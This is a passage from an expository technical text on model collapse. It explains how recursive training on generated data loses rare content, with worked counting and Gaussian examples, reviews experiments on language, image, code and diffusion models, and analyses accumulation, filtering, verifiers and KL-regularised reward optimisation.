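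## How repeated training on generated data loses rare content

The loops described so far all reward or filter the model's output. In plain recursion, each model trains on whatever its predecessor wrote, without rewards or filtering, so any damage must come from the repetition or from the training itself. Two small examples without neural networks show the effect of the repetition.

### A rare item in a thousand samples

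Suppose a model mentions a certain rare bird in one text out of 1,000. It writes 1,000 texts, and the next model sets its probabilities by counting what occurs in them. The chance that none of the texts mentions the bird is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In that case, the next model gives the bird a probability of zero, and so does every later model, because each one is trained only on its predecessor's output.

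If the bird does appear, it may appear once, as expected, or two or three times, in which case its probability rises in the next model. These gains exactly balance the losses, so the bird's average probability over many repetitions of the experiment stays at 0.001. But even after a gain, the bird can disappear in a later generation, and once its probability reaches zero, it can't return. After ten generations, the bird has vanished in about 84% of the repetitions. In the other 16%, it is on average about six times as common as at the start.

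The same arithmetic applies to many rare items at once. Suppose half of the model's texts cover 500 rare subjects, each with a probability of 0.001. About 184 of these subjects disappear in the first generation, and about 420 disappear within ten generations. On average, the remaining 80 or so still fill half of the texts, because they appear more often than before.

Larger samples reduce the risk of losing a given subject. With 10,000 texts per generation, the bird is missing from only about one sample in 22,000, but a subject that occurs once in 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of being missing.

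Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeated training on generated data must eventually leave only a single item. Each item's chance of being the one left equals its starting probability, so an item that starts at 0.1% has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

### Why typical variance shrinks while its average stays the same

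The other example uses a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve defined by a mean and a variance. Each generation draws 100 numbers from the current curve, computes their mean and variance, and uses these to define the next curve. The variance estimate is

*s*² = (1/99) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes the variance estimate unbiased, or right on average. If the first curve has a variance of 1, the expected variance therefore stays 1 in every later generation.

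A typical run shrinks all the same. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/99), or about 0.14. A 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 1.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.98, a loss of about 1% per generation. More precisely, the average logarithm of the factor is −0.0101, so after 100 generations the typical (median) variance is about

exp(−0.0101 × 100) ≈ 0.36.

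The average variance stays at 1 because about a quarter of runs end with more variance than they started with, and a few end with much more. After 1,000 generations, the typical variance is about 0.00004, and the expected variance is still 1 only because extremely rare runs have very large variance.

The tails shrink the most. At the start, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 36% of its original value, fewer than one in a million lies that far out, if the mean has not moved.

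The mean does move, however. Each new mean differs from the previous one by about a tenth of the current standard deviation, and these errors accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growth comes from the shifting mean rather than the loss of the tails.

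The average distance across runs grows only because of rare runs in which the variance becomes large. In almost every run, the variance nearly vanishes and the mean then settles. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single run, because training a large language model many times and averaging the results is too expensive.

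### Three sources of error

Both examples isolate one source of error, the finite sample. Shumailov and colleagues name two more. The first is a limited model class. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps puts much of its probability in the empty middle, however much data there is. The second is imperfect training, which fails to find the best model in the class.

With unlimited data and perfect training, a limited model class would introduce error only in the first generation. The first model belongs to that class, so the next generation could reproduce it exactly. In practice, errors from finite data, imperfect training and a limited model class occur together, and each generation trains on data that contains the previous generation's errors.

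### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine generations.

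Performance was measured by perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. When none of the original data was kept, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

As the theory predicts, later generations produced more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. But they also produced sequences that the first model would almost never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalizing repetition made the results worse and doubled perplexity.

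The models' use of beam search instead of random sampling complicates the link to the theory. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable, so it leaves out unlikely text even when the model still assigns it a reasonable probability. Some of the rare content therefore disappeared because of how the models generated text, beyond the loss that finite samples would explain.

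Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied this kind of bias directly in image models. They trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits, from scratch in every generation. They measured quality as the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity as the share of the real variety that the generated images cover. The models sampled without bias when a setting, *λ*, was 1, and favoured typical images at lower values.

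When models were trained only on generated data with unbiased sampling, the quality and diversity of their output both fell within five generations. Faint cross-hatching on generated images of faces, possibly an effect of the network's design, grew stronger with each generation. Generated images of digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With biased sampling, the digits stayed legible, but the model produced little more than one version of each.

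This bias speeds up the loss of variance in the Gaussian example. If each generation samples with 90% of the current variance, the expected variance falls to 35% of its starting value in ten generations. With unbiased sampling of 100 numbers per generation, a typical run takes about 100 generations to lose as much.

The most severe results in both papers assume that each generation's data replaces all earlier data. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed a slip in how the original article stated this assumption. Alemohammad and colleagues also tested loops that kept or added real images, which slowed the decline or, with enough fresh images, stopped it.

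### Larger language models

Studies of small models with old decoding methods leave open whether a capable language model would degrade in the same way. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original training data is public. In each of three rounds, a model generated one billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. It generated each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

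The table shows the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original training data.

| Model | Real tokens given | Score at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Perplexity, start to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 11.0 to 11.8 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 11.0 to 12.0 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 11.0 to 12.0 |
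| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 9.6 to 10.2 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 9.6 to 10.1 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 9.6 to 10.1 |

The average score fell in every round of every run, so there is no sign of self-improvement. The losses are small, at most 2.2 points after three billion generated tokens, and far milder than the degradation in the jackrabbit example.

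Nakamura and colleagues also checked whether the extra training itself caused the loss. They trained the same models for one round on a billion tokens of real text from the mixture that OLMo-2's developers used for the next stage of pre-training. The 7B model's score rose to 60.6 and the 13B model's stayed at 65.3. After a round on generated text, the scores were 59.7 and 64.5. Ordinary further training therefore doesn't explain the first-round loss. They didn't run the real-text comparison for all three rounds, so it can't show how much of the later decline is due to recursion.

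It is less clear that the models lost rare content in particular. When the 7B model wrote from nothing, its score fell most on Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark, from 29.0 to 26.0, and barely changed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is what one would expect if rarely mentioned facts disappeared first, but the 13B model lost more on reading comprehension than on trivia.

Nakamura and colleagues measured diversity by the average similarity between generated texts and found no consistent link with benchmark scores. They conclude that low diversity is probably not the main cause and suggest low quality instead. GPT-4o chose the original text over the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. However, average similarity mostly reflects common subjects, so in the example with 500 rare subjects, it could stay almost the same while most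 of those subjects disappeared.

### Code and diffusion models

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) found a similar decline in models that write programs. In each round, a model wrote a pool of programs, and the researchers selected 5,000 of them to train it on. They tested SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and models from three other families.

Without any review of the programs, all four model families got worse at solving programming tasks. Fixed checks, such as whether a program compiles, kept the code valid but did not prevent the decline, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. Every version of the experiment combined recursion with further training, so comparing the versions cannot separate their effects.

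The loss can take another form in diffusion models, which make an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Developers usually stop before the last steps, which are numerically unstable, so a trace of noise remains. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that this noise alone is enough to cause drift, even if the model learns its training data perfectly.

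In their analysis, a share *α* of each generation's training data is real and the rest comes from the previous model. Over many generations, the model's output approaches

*p*\* = *α* Σ (1 − *α*)ᵏ *B*ₖ₊₁(data), summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2, …,

where *B*ₖ₊₁(data) is the real data after *k* + 1 rounds of blurring. With 10% real data, the average part of this mixture has been through ten rounds. Blurring removes fine structure first, such as narrow peaks and the gaps between them, and leaves broad features almost intact.

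For example, if the data has two peaks at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model stops at time 0.1, the peaks merge after 15 rounds of blurring. With 10% real data, about a fifth of the limiting mixture has been blurred at least that many times. If the model stops at 0.001, the peaks stay separate for more than 1,500 rounds, and almost none of the mixture has been blurred that many times. This blurring may therefore matter little when developers stop the model very late, unless the rare content depends on very fine detail.

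Learning errors add to the drift. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that, when these errors are small, the contribution of an error made *m* generations ago is multiplied by (1 − *α*)²ᵐ, where *α* is the fraction of real data in each generation's training set. After five generations, about 35% of the contribution remains with 10% real data, but only 0.1% with 50% real data. In a ten-dimensional test, the model trained with 10% real data gradually scattered its samples over a wider area. The refitted Gaussian typically narrows instead, but researchers call both outcomes model collapse.

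### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three are based on the average error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four are based on the shape of the distribution: its variance vanishes, its separate peaks disappear or merge, its rare content disappears, or the model produces things that the real data never contained. The last is a change in how much a model improves with additional data.

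When Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 in a loop that combined real and generated faces, its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in a 2024 paper, cited the same curve as evidence that adding data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

| Definition of collapse | StyleGAN2 curve | Gaussian refitted to its own samples |
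|---|---|---|
| Any rise in average error | Yes | Yes |
| Average error grows without limit | No | Yes |
| Variance goes to zero | The error curve cannot show this | Yes |
| Rare content disappears | The error curve cannot show this | Yes |

Whether the OPT-125m experiment shows collapse also depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the work, the error rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the term includes producing text that the original model would never write, but not if it requires the error to grow without limit.

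They also question whether the most severe results apply to models trained on the web. Existing web text remains available after a model is trained, so newly generated text adds to it instead of replacing it. Under realistic conditions, they don't expect a catastrophic rise in average error, but they do expect some rare content to disappear, and say that nobody knows how much.

Their objection to replacement is weaker for self-play. R-Zero, for example, trains its solver in each round on newly written questions, and AlphaGo Zero kept only its latest 500,000 games.

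Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse, in which only one item survives, takes in the counting example. By their calculation, the number of generations is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution, which would be trillions or more with web-scale data. The entropy factor seems to make this estimate too high when there are many items. Each sample copies one from the generation before, and all the copies trace back to a single ancestor after roughly 2*D* generations, where *D* is the sample size, however varied the starting distribution was. Total collapse would still take an enormous number of generations with web-scale data, but the rarest items start to disappear in the first generation.

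### Detecting a loss that the average hides

Average loss is a poor test for rare content because rare content contributes little to it. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test set belong to rare subjects, and a model's loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) averages 3.00 on common tokens and 6.00 on rare ones. Its overall average is 3.03. After another generation, the loss is 2.95 on common tokens and 9.00 on rare ones. The overall average has improved to 3.01, although the model now gives the correct rare tokens about a twentieth of their former probability.

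The direct remedy is to measure the loss on rare content separately, which Schaeffer and colleagues call tail risk. This requires knowing in advance which content is rare. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists signs that don't require this knowledge, including falling entropy, fewer distinct word sequences and more probability on the most frequent tokens.

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) tested entropy as an early warning. In five runs with a small model trained on children's stories, entropy on a fixed set of examples fell below half its starting value before perplexity rose sharply, with a median lead of two generations. Zhang then repeated the experiment on Wikipedia text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters.

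| Generation | Entropy, generated text only | Perplexity, generated text only | Entropy, with 10% real text | Perplexity, with 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

By generation 3, the model trained only on generated text had lost 39% of its entropy, but its perplexity was still better than at the start, so anyone tracking only perplexity would have concluded that the model had improved.

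Falling entropy is not a reliable sign of collapse, though. In the model trained only on generated text, entropy fell below 1.74, half its starting value, in generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from the previous generation. In the model trained with 10% real text, entropy fell below that level in generation 2, yet the model never collapsed. Entropy can also fall because a model has learned something and become more confident for good reason.

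Rare content can degrade even when a separate count of it doesn't fall. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image models on a mixture of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up 20%. Each generation trained on 72 real images and 56 generated ones altered with random noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of typical bags, those it recognized most confidently, had fallen to 57% of its original level. The noise had distorted the typical bags and turned some T-shirts into shapes that the classifier labelled as bags.

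Running many complete loops to find out when this happens is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to predict it:

1. They run a few short loops to collect examples of generated data.
2. They build training sets with different numbers of rare examples, train a model once on each, and measure how much rare content it produces.
3. They calculate how likely each number of rare examples is in the next training set, and repeat the calculation for six rounds.

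The method estimates the probability that a model will produce typical rare examples at less than half their original share. For one setting with the T-shirts and bags, it predicted a 34.6% risk, and 35.4% of 192 complete loops failed. In tests with simple two-dimensional data, its average error was 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of model. The error was 16.4 points for a standard version of the tenth, a diffusion sampler called DDIM, because that model accumulated new kinds of errors over repeated rounds that did not show up in a single round of training.

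The method predicts what happens to a rare group that the researchers have already chosen, so it can't identify which groups are at risk. Nobody could define and track every group this way for a language model with millions of rare subjects. Each training set also had only 128 examples.

### What selection adds in self-play

In plain recursion, the model trains on its own output as it comes, so chance decides which rare items disappear, and sampling favours no item on average. Self-play selects or rewards some outputs over others. Song, Cai and Zhao write this as a change to the training data:

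*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) *r*(*c*) / *Z*.

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the model writes program *c*, *r*(*c*) is the probability that the program passes review, and *Z* rescales the results to total 100%. If every program has the same chance of passing, *q* equals *p*, and the loop is plain recursion again. Song and colleagues saw a model approach this case when it reviewed its own code. Its approval scores rose while its programs solved fewer tasks.

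If programs that use one method pass review more often than programs that use another, selection favours the same method every round. Suppose a model starts out using two methods equally often, and programs that use method A pass review 80% of the time, compared with 40% for method B. If training reproduces the selected data exactly, the odds in favour of A double each round, and after ten rounds the model uses B in about one in 1,000 programs. Larger samples slow the losses that occur when a model is repeatedly trained on its output without selection, but they don't slow the loss caused by selection.

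Self-play loops also use finite samples, so a rare correct solution can disappear if the model happens not to write it in a given round, or if the reward favours a different answer when it does. An external check can prevent the reward from favouring a wrong answer, but it cannot approve a solution that the model no longer writes.

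## When fresh data or filtering stops the loss

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two training setups. In the first, which the most severe results assume, each generation's new data replaces all earlier data. In the second, data accumulates, so every model trains on the original data plus everything generated since.

### Ten generations with and without the old data

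Estimating an average shows why replacing old data differs from accumulating it. Suppose a model estimates the average of a batch of numbers from real data, generates a new batch of the same size centred on its estimate, and estimates the average again. Each batch adds an independent random error of the same typical size. If each new batch replaces the old one, the errors add up in full, so the expected squared error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first.

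If the batches accumulate, the pool in generation *i* holds *i* of them. The earlier batches average to the current estimate, so only the random error in the new batch can move it. That batch makes up 1/*i* of the pool, so its error has weight 1/*i* and its squared error has weight 1/*i*².

The same holds for linear regression, which here fits *d* weights to *T* noisy examples per generation. With noise of variance *σ*², the expected squared error is

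*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n* under replacement, and

*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) under accumulation.

The sum in the second formula stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, equal batches | 10 | 100 |
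| Replacement, batch size proportional to generation number | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Accumulation of generated data | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same amount of data, all real | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |

In the second row, each model trains on as much data as under accumulation, but all of it comes from the latest model. The error still grows without limit, so keeping the old data helps in a way that more data alone does not. The last row shows that real data would have reduced the error tenfold in ten generations, whereas generated data never reduces it below its first value.

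In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained a new model from scratch in each generation on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss on test stories rose for every model under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation.

Their image models, trained on photographs of faces, did less well, with error rising even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. A model can therefore lose rare content even when its average error stays bounded.

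Keeping the original texts in the training pool at least makes such a loss reversible in principle. If one of the original 1,000 texts mentions a bird and none of the second generation's 1,000 do, the bird's share of the pool falls to one in 2,000 instead of zero, and a later model may still write about it.

### A small share of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied whether more data keeps improving a model when a fixed share of that data is synthetic. For linear regression with *n* examples, the error is approximately

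*σ*²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels is from the real one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. With 100 weights and *σ*² = *c*² = 1, the errors are roughly as follows.

| Synthetic share | 10,000 examples | 1 million examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
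| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |

Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% synthetic data can cause model collapse. They use "collapse" to mean only that the error stops falling. In the example, 1% synthetic data makes little difference until the dataset approaches a million examples.

Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the problem. As the dataset grows, the best weight for them approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them.

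Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and generated children's stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from adding more data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but in these runs it only slowed. Larger models did better than smaller ones when trained on less than about 10 billion generated tokens, but worse above 30 billion.

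These results are compatible with the limit of 1.64. Accumulating data keeps the error from growing, but if a share of the data remains synthetic, adding real data helps much less than it otherwise would.

### When accumulation fails

The regression proof covers one simple kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the result to any family of distributions that meets certain conditions. Each generation adds *n* samples to the pool, and the next model is the one that makes the whole pool most probable. After *T* generations, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the distance between the model's *d* parameters and the true ones is at most

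*C* √(log(4*d*/*δ*) / *n*).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of generations, *T*, even though the share of real data shrinks toward zero. The number of samples per generation only has to grow as a power of the logarithm of *T*.

The proof requires that all models in the family allow the same outcomes, that their probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that the data determines every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir consider these conditions at least approximately realistic for neural networks. The last condition is doubtful for large networks, because many settings of the weights produce the same output.

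They also construct a family of models that violates the smoothness condition and collapses in the second generation, even though all the original data stays in the pool. The real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model, which generates *n* samples, is almost perfect but gives a probability of about 1/(4*n*) to values between 2 and 3. About one time in five, at least one sample falls there. The family includes models with an extremely narrow spike, and placing that spike on the stray sample makes the pool as a whole so much more probable that the second model does this, even though it then fits everything else badly. The example is artificial, but it proves that keeping the original data isn't always enough to prevent collapse.

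Training on all the accumulated data also takes more compute each generation, because the pool keeps growing. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) kept all the data but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size. Test loss worsened gradually instead of explosively. In the averaging example, using random subsets the size of one batch raises the long-run error from 1.64 to about 2.9 times the first generation's error.

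### Data of unknown origin

The web mixes real and generated text, and developers often can't tell which is which. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) analysed this case in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. In their setup, a share *α* of each round's new examples comes from the previous model and the rest from the real distribution, without labels.

When an average is estimated from all the accumulated data, the error falls at a rate that depends on *α*, the fraction of new data that is synthetic. If *α* is below ½, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, as it would with real data. Above ½, it falls only as 1/*t*^(2(1−*α*)). When 90% of the new data is synthetic, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds, instead of ten times as many.

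If all the later data is synthetic, using only the first real batch gives a lower error than weighting all batches equally (1 instead of 1.64).

Errors in classification can be more permanent. Amin and colleagues prove that if each generation chooses the classifier with the fewest mistakes on its data, accuracy can stop improving once *α* exceeds one half. Where the previous model is wrong, most new labels then repeat its mistake, so the classifier that best fits the data repeats it too. Other algorithms can still learn the correct rule at any level of contamination, but the proof doesn't account for how much computing they would need.

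Accumulation can also fail before the final model is trained. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied pipelines that first use the previous model's labels to choose which variables to keep. If those labels make an irrelevant variable look more useful than a relevant one, a larger pool only makes the wrong ranking more certain, and later training cannot use the discarded variable. Accumulation prevents this only if the relevant variables still rank higher in the pooled data.

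### Models that train on one another

In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) extended the analysis from one model to a network. An arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. A stable source has no incoming arrows and can be real data or a model that never changes after its initial training on real data.

They prove, for linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, that collapse depends on how the arrows connect. A model collapses if it receives data, directly or through others, from a model with no path back to a stable source. Their example has two stable sources, A and B, and four models that keep training:

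| Model | Trains on | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| C | A and B | No |
| D | Only its own output | Yes |
| E | B and D | Yes |
| F | Only C | No |

F has no direct access to a stable source, but everything it learns from C can be traced to one. E has direct access to B but still collapses because D keeps passing on its growing errors. Judging E and F by the share of their data that is synthetic would therefore give the wrong answer for both.

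### Filtering by the model's own confidence

Keeping old data limits the damage from recursion but doesn't identify which outputs are worth training the next model on. A filter can do this, and the one that requires the least extra work uses the model's own confidence.

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error of unfiltered recursive training grows exponentially without enough real data. It then analyzes a filter that scores a model's outputs by the model's internal confidence and keeps only those that pass to train the next generation. The paper's error bounds for finite samples show that this filter alone can prevent collapse, even when all the training data is synthetic. The paper also extends the analysis to language models and derives conditions for stability.

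A theorem that confidence filtering keeps recursive training stable has to assume that confidence contains some information about quality. If the filter passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, the result is plain recursion, which is provably unstable. The theorem guarantees only stability, and a closed loop still can't add new facts.

Confidence may become less informative as training continues. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports a single-seed test in which selecting data by the model's own confidence increased its overconfidence. Models also tend to be more confident about common content, so a strict confidence filter can remove outputs that are rare but correct.

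A filter based on the model's own answers can preserve some variety. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) compares several filters for mathematics using Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs overlap in wording. Without a filter, the overlap doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. It rose to only about 0.40 with either majority voting, which relies on the model's own answers, or an external check of the final answer. Self-BLEU does not measure whether the selected answers were correct.

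### What an imperfect external verifier does

An external verifier can bring new information into the loop, but it brings its own errors too. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied this in linear regression. Their verifier has its own idea of the correct weights, *θ*_c, which may differ from the true weights *θ*\*. It accepts an example with input *x* and label *y* if

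|*y* − *x*ᵀ*θ*_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *σ*_c,

where *r* controls how strict it is and *σ*_c allows for noise. The model never sees *θ*_c, only whether the verifier accepts each example.

Filtering makes the next estimate less variable but pulls it toward *θ*_c. One round therefore helps if it removes more random error than it adds bias. Over many rounds, the model's weights converge to *θ*_c if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, so the final model is correct if *θ*_c is. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence without changing where it ends. Without a verifier, more data can limit the accumulated noise but can't produce lasting improvement, because nothing pulls the estimate in any direction.

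A one-dimensional example shows how early gains can reverse. Suppose the correct value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.5, and the model starts at −1. If each round moves the model 30% of the way to the verifier's estimate, it goes to −0.55, −0.24 and −0.01. After three rounds it is almost correct, so an experiment that stopped there would show only improvement. With more rounds, the model moves to 0.14 and 0.25 and eventually settles at 0.5.

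Yi and colleagues tested the idea on an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits. The verifier was a separate network trained on up to 60,000 real digits, and in each round they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that it rated most realistic. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the model's FID was 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a model trained directly on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, FID stopped improving early or got worse. Most of the information behind the improvement came from real images that the generator was never trained on.

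Another experiment trained SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarize news. The filter compared each generated summary with a human-written reference and kept the closest 12.5%. Scores improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while scores without filtering fluctuated around the starting level. Because the filter used correct references, the experiment supports filtering with good outside information but doesn't test how a biased verifier affects a language model.

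Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, trained a network to pull parameters toward good values in a similar way. The network learns from samples that people or a machine have labelled as good, so outside information enters through the labels. They say the method works with a constant number of samples per generation, but their theorem assumes that the random error per generation shrinks to zero, which normally requires a growing number of samples.

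### How a biased filter speeds up the loss

Even a verifier that models real data well may be based on too little of it. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organizations that can't pool their records, such as hospitals and banks. Each organization filters synthetic data by comparing it with its own small, unrepresentative set of records.

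A hospital that has never treated a rare disease may reject accurate synthetic records of it as unrealistic. The next model is then trained on fewer of these records and generates fewer, and the same filter rejects most of them. Qiao and colleagues prove that this kind of selection speeds up collapse and that diversity declines as a power of the number of rounds. In their experiments, filtering against a reference that several organizations built together reduced the loss of diversity.

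We can reconcile the findings on filters by comparing how often a filter accepts good outputs with how often it accepts bad ones. Suppose a model starts with only good outputs, and each round of training turns 2% of the good ones bad. The filter then selects the outputs for the next round.

| How often bad outputs pass, compared with good ones | What happens to the share of bad outputs |
|---|---|
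| Half as often | It levels off at 4% |
| Equally often | It exceeds 50% after 35 rounds |
| Twice as often | It exceeds 50% after six rounds |

The filter in the first row is far from perfect, but it removes errors fast enough to offset the new ones. Filtering by confidence can do this as long as the model usually has lower confidence when it is wrong. If the model has the highest confidence in its errors, the filter selects for them, as in the last row.

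An imperfect external verifier may start out in the first row because it catches some of the generator's errors. As training removes those errors, a growing share of the remaining ones are errors the verifier accepts, so its advantage disappears and the gains stop. The hospital's filter fails because it treats accurate but unfamiliar records as errors. In each case, the filter helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the generator's mistakes or favour its most common outputs.

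### Which conditions self-play meets

Most self-play loops, including R-Zero, replace their data instead of accumulating it. Keeping every batch wouldn't fully prevent degradation, because even the first batch comes from the model, so the pool may contain no real data. The accumulation theorems also guarantee only that the model will stay near its starting quality, while self-play is meant to improve it.

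Language models have some protection that these theorems leave out. Self-play usually starts from a model trained on a large amount of human text, and what the model learned from that text stays in its weights until new updates overwrite it. A frozen copy of the model can also act as a stable source. This may help explain why training on the original model's fixed majority votes stayed stable in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, although regression theorems can't establish that explanation for a large network.

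The choice of filter separates the loops more clearly:

| Loop | What happens to earlier data | What selects or scores the answers | Does it share the generator's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | New questions replace it | The solver's votes | Yes |
| R-Diverse | Stored questions make up 30% of training | The solver's votes | Yes |
| Language Self-Play | New queries and answers replace it | Mainly an outside reward model | Partly |
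| Propose, Solve, Verify | Tasks accumulate, solutions are new each round | A proof checker | No, for whether a program meets its specification |

R-Zero meets neither condition, and R-Diverse meets only the first, in part. Of the four, only Propose, Solve, Verify has a fully independent filter.

Language Self-Play resembles training with an imperfect external verifier. The older reward model favoured answers in Python, so more rounds with it would probably have made the language model answer in Python more often.

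## How reward optimization concentrates a model on a few answers

When each generation of a model is trained on the previous one's output without rewards, rare content is lost by chance. Reward optimization narrows a model's output by design, because it moves probability toward high-scoring answers. Even a perfect external check doesn't prevent this narrowing. For example, if a model can write a sorting program in five ways and a test suite correctly approves all five, training can still produce a model that writes only one of them.

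### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

For a single question, let *R*(*y*) be the reward for answer *y*. Developers often train a model *π* to maximize

*J*(*π*) = Σ *π*(*y*) *R*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) log [*π*(*y*) / *π*_ref(*y*)].

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model *π*_ref, and *β* sets its strength.

Without the penalty, the model with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this distribution collapse and distinguishes it from poor exploration and faulty rewards. If several answers tie for the highest score, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the same average reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such ties are normal when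 a checker marks answers only right or wrong. A model that always writes the same sorting program then scores as well as one that uses all five.

With the penalty, there is exactly one best model:

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* rescales the probabilities to total 100%. To see why, solve this formula for *R*(*y*) and substitute the result into *J*, which gives

*J*(*π*) = *β* log *Z* − *β* *D*(*π*‖*π*\*).

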